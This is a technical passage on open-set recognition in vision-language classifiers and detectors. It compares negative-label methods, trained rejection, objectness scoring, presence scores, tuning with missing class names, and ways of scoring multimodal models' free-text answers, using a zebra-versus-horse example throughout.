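The problem is easy to see when the mean average precision is 0.7, but harder to see with OV-DETR. Its number of correct boxes at 95% precision is the same in all three rows, and its published recall rises from 47.3% to 55.7% only because the denominator shrinks. Yet its AuPR of 84.7% looks much better than 75.8%, and Miller and colleagues single it out as the only detector that improves clearly, loses little and responds strongly to the number of queries.

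A plain threshold also does better than negative queries. At 95% recall and without negative queries, OV-DETR returns about 15,030 correct boxes and 240,000 open-set errors. Adding the 100 words as negative queries leaves as many errors but 1,600 fewer correct boxes. Under the binormal approximation used for the classifiers, which fits OV-DETR well, the original detector's average precision is about 87% over the range of correct boxes that remain when the words are added. So the words do not seem to have improved OV-DETR.

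On Detic, five random vectors cut errors from 495,200 to 6,346, but raising the threshold would do nearly as well. By the same approximation, raising it until 10,070 correct boxes remained would leave about 7,000 errors.

A report of AuPR therefore also needs a measure of task performance, such as accuracy or mean average precision, which is why Miller and colleagues plot the two against each other. When a remedy removes true positives, it also helps to convert the percentages to counts and compare them with the counts from a threshold alone.

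Task performance isn't sufficient by itself either. With 100 words, ViLD's mean average precision rose slightly, but its AuPR fell by five points.

### Choosing words that are far from the list

Some random strings work much better than others. On ImageBind, for example, "awy" was especially good at catching unlisted objects. This suggests choosing negative queries instead of drawing them at random.

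Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced NegLabel, which picks real words that differ in meaning from everything on the list. It compares the text embedding of each noun and adjective in WordNet with those of the listed names. A candidate's score is the 5th percentile of its distances (negative cosine similarities) to the listed names. This is close to the distance to the nearest name, but a few odd names on the list can't distort it. The 10,000 highest-scoring candidates become negative queries.

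Instead of asking which query wins, NegLabel asks what share of the softmax total goes to the listed names. For $N$ listed names and $M$ negative words, with similarities $s_i$ and $s^n_j$, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s^n_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

A picture that scores below a threshold is rejected, and any other picture gets the best listed name. Adding up the softmax values of the listed names helps when the list contains many similar classes. A picture of a husky that matches "husky" and "malamute" equally well has a low maximum softmax value but a high sum, and it shouldn't be rejected just because the classifier can't distinguish the two breeds.

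With 10,000 words, some will match a known picture by coincidence. NegLabel limits the effect by dividing the words into 100 groups, computing $S$ for each group and averaging. Since $S$ lies between 0 and 1, one such match can lower the average by at most 0.01.

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why more negative words help. It assumes that each negative word "matches" a known picture with probability $p_1$ and an unknown one with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other words. With $M$ negative words, the number of matches has mean $Mp$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$, where $p$ is $p_1$ for known pictures and $p_2$ for unknown ones. With invented values of 1% and 2%, 100 words give an average of one match for known pictures and two for unknown ones, which is too close to separate the groups reliably. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and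 200 and the standard deviations are about 10 and 14, so the groups hardly overlap.

Real words aren't independent, and words later in the ranking are closer to the listed names, so they match known images more often. As expected, the gains therefore stop as more words are added. The table shows the average AuROC on the usual four collections of unknown images, with ImageNet's 1,000 names as the list.

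| Number of negative words | Farthest from the list | Chosen at random from WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| 50,000 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

The 100 farthest words are nearly useless. According to Jiang and colleagues, they are far from both known and unknown pictures, so they don't help separate the two. With 10,000 words, selecting the farthest ones instead of random ones raises AuROC by about two points and lowers the share of unknown pictures accepted at 95% recall from 34.7% to 25.4%. MCM, which uses no negative words, has an AuROC of 90.8% and accepts 43.9% of unknown pictures at the same recall.

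The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. NegLabel accepts only 1.9% of the iNaturalist pictures, which in this benchmark all show plants, but 43.6% of the Textures pictures. WordNet's many plant names probably help with iNaturalist. The source of the negative words also matters. With English Wikipedia titles instead of WordNet, average AuROC was 88.2%, which is lower than for MCM, which uses no negative words.

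### Why distant words miss the zebra

NegLabel's selection rule tends to leave out words for objects similar to those on the list. In an invented example, the list is horse, cow and car, and there is one group of 100 negative words. "Zebra" would be one of the last words the rule chose because it is similar to "horse", although it would be the best negative query for a zebra.

| Photograph | Listed names | Negative words | Score $S$ |
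|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.27, 0.24, 0.18 | All at 0.19 | 97% |
| Teapot | 0.17, 0.15, 0.14 | "kettle" at 0.22, the rest at 0.16 | 0.6% |
| Zebra, with "zebra" replacing one of the words | 0.27, 0.24, 0.18 | "zebra" at 0.31, the rest at 0.19 | 2% |

The teapot is easy to reject because a distant word, "kettle", describes it, but the zebra is accepted as a horse because the rule has excluded words close to "horse". This fits the gap of almost 20 points between NegLabel's AUROCs on near and far unknowns. A user who knows which similar animals live near the camera should add their names by hand, after checking on labelled pictures that "zebra" and "donkey" don't match too many horses.

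A language model can supply such candidates, as it does in NegAS, a method for detectors by Zhang and colleagues. NegAS keeps the proposed negative labels with the lowest minimum similarity to the listed names. Taken literally, this rule is looser than NegLabel's, because a word qualifies if it is far from just one listed name. "Zebra" could be chosen because it is far from "car", even though it is close to "horse".

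### Choosing words with the help of pictures

NegLabel selects negative words by comparing them with the listed names, but a classifier compares words with pictures, and a word that is far from every listed name can still be close to a picture. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* gives the example of a picture of a triceratops that scored higher for "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, than for "triceratops". The paper's method, InterNeg, therefore selects negative words using pictures of the listed classes.

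For each class $i$, it averages the embeddings of 16 training pictures to get a vector $p_i$. With $e_i$ for the embedding of the class name and $e_w$ for that of a candidate word, the word qualifies only if

$$\cos(e_w, p_i) < \cos(e_i, p_i) \quad \text{for every class } i$$

For a candidate word to qualify, the average picture of each class must be closer to its own class name than to the candidate. InterNeg then adds up these differences in closeness over all classes and keeps the 2,000 words with the largest totals. "Zebra" might well qualify when "horse" is one of the classes, but more distant words still rank higher.

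InterNeg also creates negative queries during use. When a picture looks clearly unknown, it searches for an invented "word", a set of vectors chosen so that the embedding of "a photo of" plus that word is as similar as possible to the picture's embedding. If the result passes the same test as ordinary words, it is added to the negative queries, up to 2,000. The next table shows the two ideas separately, again on the usual four collections.

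| Words selected by | Queries made from test pictures | AuROC | Unknowns accepted at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to names (NegLabel) | No | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| Distance to pictures | No | 94.6% | 24.1% |
| Distance to names | Yes | 97.1% | 14.8% |
| Distance to pictures | Yes | 97.4% | 14.0% |

Most of InterNeg's improvement comes from using the test pictures, not from selecting better words, so its results depend partly on which pictures it has already processed, although changing their order had little effect. On near unknowns, InterNeg raised AuROC from NegLabel's 75.2% to 82.2%, but the share of unknowns accepted at 95% recall fell only from 69% to 65%.

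The paper describes InterNeg as requiring no training. It does not train the model's weights, but it does need labelled pictures of every listed class. Four pictures per class were enough to beat earlier methods, but one was not. Collecting these pictures is fairly easy for three kinds of animal, but harder for a user who wants to type in new names at will.

### "Something else" and "not a dog"

The simpler option of adding one prompt that means "none of these" can't work as intended with a model like CLIP, because the text encoder processes each prompt separately. The embedding of "something else" is the same whether or not "zebra" is on the list, so the phrase has the same limits as a detector's single background embedding. Detectors that process the whole list together, such as Grounding DINO, could in principle make the phrase's meaning depend on the other names, but ordinary training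 on captions doesn't ensure that they do.

Negating each name separately looks more promising. The system could compare "a photo of a dog" with "a photo that is not of a dog" and reject the picture if the negated prompt wins. Let $e_{\text{dog}}$ be the embedding of the plain prompt and $e_{\text{dog}} + \delta$ that of the negated one. Ignoring small differences in length, the negated prompt wins when

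$$e^I \cdot \delta > 0$$

The comparison doesn't depend on the word "dog" unless $\delta$ does. If adding "not" shifts every prompt in roughly the same direction, the test measures only how well the picture matches that direction. For negation to work, $\delta$ would have to point away from dogs in one prompt and away from horses in another. Captions mostly describe what is in a picture, so training on them does little to teach the encoder these different shifts.

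CLIPN (2023) trains an additional text encoder for negative prompts on auxiliary data. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it had an average AuROC of 93.1% on the usual four collections and accepted 31.1% of unknown pictures at 95% recall. That is better than MCM but slightly worse than NegLabel, which leaves the model unchanged and needs only a dictionary.

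## Changing the model: trained rejection and classification without a list

Negative queries can only use the similarities that the model already produces, so if a zebra's embedding is closer to "horse" than to every negative query, the system accepts "horse". Training can move the embeddings so that unlisted objects are near a class reserved for them. This requires training examples of objects that nobody has listed, which are hard to find.

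### Training a detector on artificial unknowns

Su and colleagues create stand-ins for the missing examples. Their detector, OOVDet, builds on RegionCLIP and adds a single class for everything not on the list. They train this class using a text embedding to represent it, image regions to go with that embedding, and a penalty that keeps those regions away from the listed classes.

The text embedding starts from the listed names. ChatGPT writes several question-and-answer prompts for each name, the text encoder embeds them, and the software adds random noise. It then describes the embeddings for class $i$ by a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share. For a noisy candidate $v$, it computes the Mahalanobis distance

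$$D_i(v) = \sqrt{(v - \mu_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu_i)}$$

This distance accounts for how much the prompts vary in each direction, so a step of a given length counts for more where they vary less. The candidate with the largest distance, which is the least likely under the distribution, becomes the embedding of the unknown class. Training adjusts the image embeddings to fit this vector. If they stayed fixed, a single vector would be a poor match for many kinds of object.

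The image regions come from the ordinary training images. For each region that might contain an object, the software computes how strongly each channel of an inner layer affects the highest similarity score. It compares the pattern of these effects with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes shares that add up to one, and treats an improbable pattern as a sign of uncertainty. The three most uncertain regions and an equal number of background regions stand in for unknown objects.

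The penalty depends on how crowded the embedding space is around each stand-in. With $z$ for the stand-in's embedding, $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for stored embeddings of listed objects, and $h$ for a width that the developer chooses, the estimated density $\hat{p}(z)$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2 / (2h^2)}$$

The penalty is proportional to $\max(\log \hat{p}(z) - \log \tau,\, 0)$. It is zero when the density is below the threshold $\tau$, and otherwise it pushes the stand-in toward a less dense region. This assumes that real unknown objects also belong in the sparse areas between listed classes. That assumption seems less safe for a zebra than for a teapot, because a zebra's embedding may well start out among the horse embeddings.

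On OOV-COCO, the benchmark with 40 listed and 40 unlisted classes, OOVDet made about half as many open-set errors as RegionCLIP.

| Method | Open-set errors | Unlisted objects found and marked unknown | mAP, listed classes with training boxes | mAP, listed classes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegionCLIP, modified | 8,252 | 16.8% | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| Max Energy | 4,278 | 21.6% | 48.0 | 7.2 |
| OOVDet | 4,222 | 27.6% | 51.2 | 15.9 |

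(mAP is mean average precision.) Su and colleagues modified the RegionCLIP in the first row, giving it an unknown class too, trained on uncertain regions. Max Energy uses the same base detector but selects the uncertain regions by their energy, an older score. It achieves almost 99% of the reduction in errors, so OOVDet's more elaborate procedure adds very little to that reduction. OOVDet's clearer advantages are finding more of the unlisted objects and doing better on listed classes for which it had no training boxes.

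Even so, it fails to mark 72% of the unlisted objects as unknown, and it is much worse at detecting listed classes that had no training boxes than those that did. Su and colleagues produced these results themselves, on benchmarks they assembled, and report one figure per method with no margin of error.

Another weakness is sensitivity to the width $h$. A listed object at a distance of 1 from a stand-in contributes 46% of its maximum to the sum when $h$ is 0.8, but only 0.4% when $h$ is 0.3. The next table shows the effect on OOV-VOC, the smaller benchmark.

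| Width $h$ | Unlisted objects found and marked unknown | mAP, listed classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.3% | 57.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 57.7 |
| 0.7 | 54.4% | 58.4 |
| 0.8 (chosen) | 56.4% | 58.7 |
| 0.9 | 73.3% | 58.0 |

Accuracy on listed classes hardly changes, while the ability to spot unlisted objects nearly disappears and then returns. A developer who checked only the listed classes would miss this. So although OOVDet needs no labelled unknown objects for training, anyone who uses it on new data needs some to check the settings.

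Finding more unknown objects also does not guarantee fewer false labels. When Su and colleagues changed how much noise they added to the prompts, one setting raised the share of unlisted objects found from 56% to 71% but increased open-set errors from 2,142 to 2,487. Both can rise together because a detector can put an "unknown" box and a "horse" box on the same zebra.

A larger image encoder reduced errors about as much as OOVDet's method did. On OOV-VOC, OOVDet made 425 fewer errors than the modified RegionCLIP, and a larger encoder removed another 447.

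Trained rejection may also weaken one advantage of an open-vocabulary detector, the ability to add classes by name after training. OOVDet trains with the names of all the listed classes, including those without training boxes. If "zebra" is not among them, training may push zebra-like regions towards the unknown class, and the detector might still classify them as unknown after a user adds "zebra". The benchmarks use the same list in training and testing, so they do not measure this effect.

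### Is there an object here at all?

A detector can also learn to recognise objectness, the property of containing an object of any class. If a region clearly contains an object but matches no listed name, the system can report an unknown object. Objectness is central to open-world detection, in which a detector marks unknown objects, people label some of them, and the detector then learns the new classes.

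Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, add an objectness score to a finished detector without retraining it. Their system, NAN-SPOT, uses Deformable DETR, a conventional detector with fixed classes, so its results show what the idea can do and not how open-vocabulary detectors perform. The score starts with the detector's last hidden layer. For a vector $z$ from that layer,

$$\lVert z \rVert_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\text{number of } z_i \text{ above zero}}$$

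The vectors (4, 0, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 1) both add up to 6, but the first scores 3 and the second 1.5, because the second's activity is spread over four units instead of two. This measure separates unknown objects from background better than the detector's confidence does, but it also gives high values to small fragments and to boxes along the edge of the picture. NAN-SPOT therefore passes the measure, the confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the edges to a small classifier, which estimates whether the box contains any object.

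A box with a confidence of at least 0.25 keeps its class name. A box with lower confidence but high objectness becomes "unknown", and the rest count as background.

The small classifier needs labelled unknown objects for training. Annotators marked both known and unknown objects in 504 pictures, of which 80% are used to train the classifier and 20% to set the confidence threshold. OW-DETR, one of the open-world detectors in the comparison, instead estimates during training which unlabelled regions contain objects and uses these estimates as labels.

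For the test, Zhang, Lu and Betz relabelled an existing collection, raising the number of marked unknown objects in 890 pictures from 433 to 1,853. The 80 COCO classes count as known.

| Detector | mAP, known classes | Unknown objects found | Open-set errors | Training time in GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 45.7 | 13.5% | 3,755 | 323 |
| CAT | 49.9 | 9.6% | 4,131 | 476 |
| PROB | 48.4 | 37.6% | 1,855 | 140 |
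| HYP-OW | 48.6 | 37.5% | 881 | 142 |
| NAN-SPOT | 49.3 | 39.2% | 308 | 0.02 |

The training time for NAN-SPOT covers only the added classifier, since the detector was already trained. NAN-SPOT makes far fewer open-set errors but finds only slightly more unknown objects than PROB and HYP-OW. Without the new measure, the added classifier still found 37.4% of the unknown objects, so most of its ability to find them comes from the other inputs and the labelled examples.

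Relabelling changed the result almost as much as a change of method might. With fuller labels on nearly the same pictures, NAN-SPOT's open-set errors rose from 104 to 308, and the share of unknown objects it found fell from 48.1% to 39.2%. Many of the additional errors were probably there before but weren't counted because nobody had labelled the objects.

NAN-SPOT checks confidence first and uses objectness only for boxes with low confidence, which is decisive for the horse camera. A zebra that scores 0.2 for "horse" can become "unknown", but one that scores 0.7 is still labeled "horse". The threshold is chosen to balance accuracy on known classes against the share of unknown objects found, with no weight given to false labels. Objectness therefore helps more with obstacles that a detector would otherwise ignore than with confident confusion between similar animals.

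### Separating "whether" from "where"

SAM 3 multiplies each candidate object's score by a presence score, which estimates whether the requested thing is in the picture at all. The candidate scores then only need to indicate where the thing would be if it were present.

Suppose someone asks for "horse" in a picture of a lone zebra. The zebra is the best candidate, with a score of 0.7, but the presence score is 0.1. The product is 0.07, and any sensible threshold rejects it. Now a horse walks into the picture. The presence score rises to 0.95, and the zebra's product rises to 0.67, although nothing about the zebra has changed. (All the figures are invented.)

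Since the presence score is the same for every candidate in a picture, it cannot change their order. It helps most when nothing in the scene fits the request, which is common for wildlife cameras. In a mixed herd, the system still has to rely on the candidate scores.

SAM 3 learns to predict the presence score from hard negatives in its training data, and Carion and colleagues did not need to know the unlisted objects' names to use them. A picture of a zebra with the phrase "horse" marked as absent is enough. This supervision suits open-vocabulary models better than a fixed unknown class because it teaches the model when a name does not fit, which may carry over to names that a user adds later.

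### When tuning makes matters worse

Many users adapt a model to their own pictures, which can strengthen the closed-set assumption. In a common method that needs no human labels, CLIP labels the pictures with names from the list, and the software keeps the most confidently labeled pictures for each name as training data. If the list includes "horse" but not "zebra", zebra photographs that CLIP confidently labels "horse" become training examples of horses.

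Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, measured the effect on eight image collections, including birds, cars, flowers, textures and satellite pictures. They withheld 20%, 30% or 40% of the class names during tuning but left the pictures of those classes in the unlabelled training data. The tuning changed only 16 vectors, which replace prompt words such as "a photo of a" around the class name. They restored all the names to the list for the test.

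The table gives average accuracy over all classes for CLIP without tuning, nine existing tuning methods, and Qin and colleagues' own method, LSR.

| Names withheld | CLIP, no tuning | Best existing method | Worst existing method | LSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 58.5% |
| 30% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 49.6% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 54.8% | 54.6% | 47.8% | 57.1% |

With 40% of the names missing, each of the nine existing methods lowered CLIP's accuracy on average. All nine lowered it on birds and cars, but seven raised it on satellite pictures, where untuned CLIP gets only 54.5% right and has more room to improve. Two tuning methods also cut a stronger 2025 model's accuracy on aircraft from 55.2% to 40.8%.

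LSR is designed to account for the missing classes without using their names. A small network turns each picture into seven invented "words", which the text encoder turns into an embedding. The software sorts the embeddings into twice as many clusters as there are names and discards clusters that match very few pictures. The remaining clusters act as nameless classes during tuning, so zebra photographs can form their own group instead of all counting as horses.

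On the four collections where Qin and colleagues checked, the clusters that came from pictures of withheld classes covered between 65% and 92% of those classes. Using words from WordNet instead of the clusters worked much worse. With 40% of names withheld, it scored 52.5%, below CLIP without tuning. Qin and colleagues suggest that a retrieved word may match a picture well but describe something several classes share.

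LSR's improvement comes mostly from the classes whose names were provided. On pictures of the withheld classes, it largely preserves CLIP's original performance and beats it only in some settings, but it still does better than the other tuning methods. Qin and colleagues also measure how often a picture from a withheld class gets the name of any withheld class, right or wrong, and here LSR beats the best of the other methods by 4 to 5 points.

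The study restores the withheld names before the test, so it measures a pull towards the names used in tuning, not rejection. If tuning makes zebras look more like horses to the model even when "zebra" is available, it is unlikely to make the same zebras easier to reject when "zebra" is missing. The size of the effect on rejection is unknown, but a user can measure it by running the two-pass test before and after tuning. It also makes sense to tune with a longer list than the final one. The biologist could include "zebra", "donkey" and "deer" while tuning, even if she wants only horses reported.

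### Doing without the user's list

If a finite list causes the errors, a system might do better by finding names itself, an approach called vocabulary-free classification. An early method, CaSED, searches a large database for the captions that best match a picture, extracts candidate names from them, and has CLIP choose among the candidates. Each picture gets its own short list, which can include "zebra" even if nobody specified that name in advance.

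The argmax remains, however, so a zebra can still be labelled a horse if the retrieved captions mention horses but no zebras. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for three-dimensional scans with the same limitation. Its candidates are nouns from a captioning model's descriptions of the training pictures, labels from a second pass with an image detector, and random vectors close to the existing embeddings. The user no longer supplies a list, but each object in a new scan still gets the best match from this finite collection.

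Large multimodal models don't need a list of candidates at all, because they take a picture and a question and generate an answer word by word. In the sense used by Miller and colleagues, such a model cannot make an open-set error, because there is no query set for the object to be missing from. It can still call an okapi a zebra, which is as bad for someone counting zebras as choosing "zebra" from a list. The advantage is that the model might correctly name an animal no one expected.

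In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) showed 13 large multimodal models pictures from ten collections and asked, "What type of object is in this image?" The models have at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and newer ones have replaced them, but the scoring problems the study reveals remain.

Conti and colleagues scored each answer in four ways:

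- Text inclusion checks whether the answer contains the exact label.
- Llama inclusion asks a language model, Llama 3.2, whether the answer fits the label.
- Semantic similarity is the cosine between the text embeddings of the whole answer and the label.
- Concept similarity splits the answer into parts and takes the part most similar to the label.

The table below gives the scores for one model, Qwen2-VL 7B. The last column shows CLIP's accuracy when it receives the list of classes.

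| Pictures | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Concept similarity | CLIP with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects and places | 46.4 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 76.4% |
| Textures, actions, satellite pictures | 10.3 | 42.6 | 49.8 | 56.0% |
| Flowers, food, pets | 34.6 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 85.0% |
| Models of car and aircraft | 0.8 | 63.0 | 43.4 | 51.7% |

On cars and aircraft, the same answers are right 0.8% of the time by text inclusion and 63% by Llama inclusion. The labels name exact vehicle models, so an answer such as "car" never contains the label, but Llama can accept it because it is true. Another vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, has the highest Llama inclusion on these pictures (76.7) and a text inclusion of zero. This does not mean that it beats CLIP, which had to pick the exact vehicle model.

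Each measure misjudges some answers. Text inclusion rejects "sofa" for a picture labelled "couch" but accepts "trash can" for one labelled "can". Semantic similarity favours short answers, because extra words lower the score. On common objects, CaSED scores higher on this measure than Qwen2-VL 7B (58.9 against 51.9), although Llama accepts far fewer of CaSED's answers (46.3 against 78.7). Concept similarity removes the penalty for extra words, but it takes a maximum, so extra nouns can raise the score but never lower it. An answer that mentions a horse, a zebra and a donkey would get full marks for a picture of any of the three.

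Combining measures is more informative than using any one alone. Conti and colleagues use Llama inclusion to separate right answers from wrong ones and concept similarity to separate specific answers from generic ones. For a photo of a pug, "dog" is correct but generic, and "pomeranian" is wrong but specific. The distinction matters because these errors have different remedies. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an object turned an average of 12.5% of generic answers into specific ones. Adding "Be specific" led the models to give more wrong answers, both specific and generic.

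Some answers scored as wrong correctly name another object in the picture. When Conti and colleagues had a tagging model list everything visible, 30% to 60% of the answers in the "wrong and generic" group matched another object in the same picture. The same fault inflates open-set errors on ImageNet, and letting a model name objects freely does not remove it.

### Back to the list, and declining to choose

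Most users eventually need the free text to fit their own categories. The biologist's database has columns for horse, cow and car, so a further step has to assign "a plains zebra grazing" to one of them or reject it. This step can bring the open-set error back.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* describes the usual conversion, in which software embeds the model's answer as text and picks the class name with the nearest embedding. The paper compares three procedures on 31,250 ImageNet pictures with corrected labels. In the first, the model sees all 1,000 names, and an answer that is not on the list counts as wrong. The second is the same, except that the software converts answers that are not on the list to the nearest name. In the third, the model sees no list, and the software converts every answer.

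| Model | List, exact name required | List, other answers converted | No list, all answers converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |

Conversion improves accuracy when almost every picture has a right answer on the list, as here. Two of the four models did better without seeing the list, so long lists can reduce these models' accuracy too. But the rule cannot return "none of these". With horse, cow and car as the classes, it would probably replace the multimodal model's correct answer, "zebra", with "horse".

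Even on ImageNet, when Qwen3-VL gave an answer outside the list, converting it to the nearest listed name produced a correct label only 38.75% of the time. A user who cares about unlisted objects should convert only synonyms and more specific terms, such as "mare" to "horse", and treat everything else as unknown. A threshold on text similarity could automate this, but it could also convert "zebra" to "horse" because the words are similar, so it would need testing on near neighbours like any other threshold.

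The alternative is to give the model the list and allow it to decline. Standard tests are a poor measure of how well this works. In the multiple-choice version of the ImageNet test, the model chooses from four names, one of which is always right. Similar-looking wrong options lower accuracy by 10 to 15 points compared with random ones, but declining is still never correct. The full-list test includes 1,345 pictures that show nothing on the list, and the scoring counts every answer to them as correct. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy on listed classes, but on these pictures a model that always picks a name gets the same credit as one that always declines.

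Guo and colleagues' test on pictures with removed parts comes closer, because the multimodal models could answer that a part was not visible. But each question was about one named part, and choosing among several names for a visible animal may be harder or easier.

To check this, an experimenter can adapt the two-pass test. In the first pass, the model sees the full list plus the option "none of these", and the experimenter counts correct names and needless refusals. In the second pass, the experimenter removes every name that fits the picture and counts how often the model picks "none of these". Both passes are necessary because a model that always picks "none of these" would score perfectly on the second.

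Suppose a model names 80% of listed animals correctly and declines to name 60% of unlisted ones. If 100 out of 1,000 pictures show unlisted animals, the model gives 720 correct names and makes 40 open-set errors, so its open-set precision is 95%. If 500 of the pictures show unlisted animals, it gives 400 correct names and makes 200 errors, and precision drops to 67%. A plain text answer comes without a confidence score, so the user can't improve precision by raising a threshold. They can only reword the question and run both passes again.
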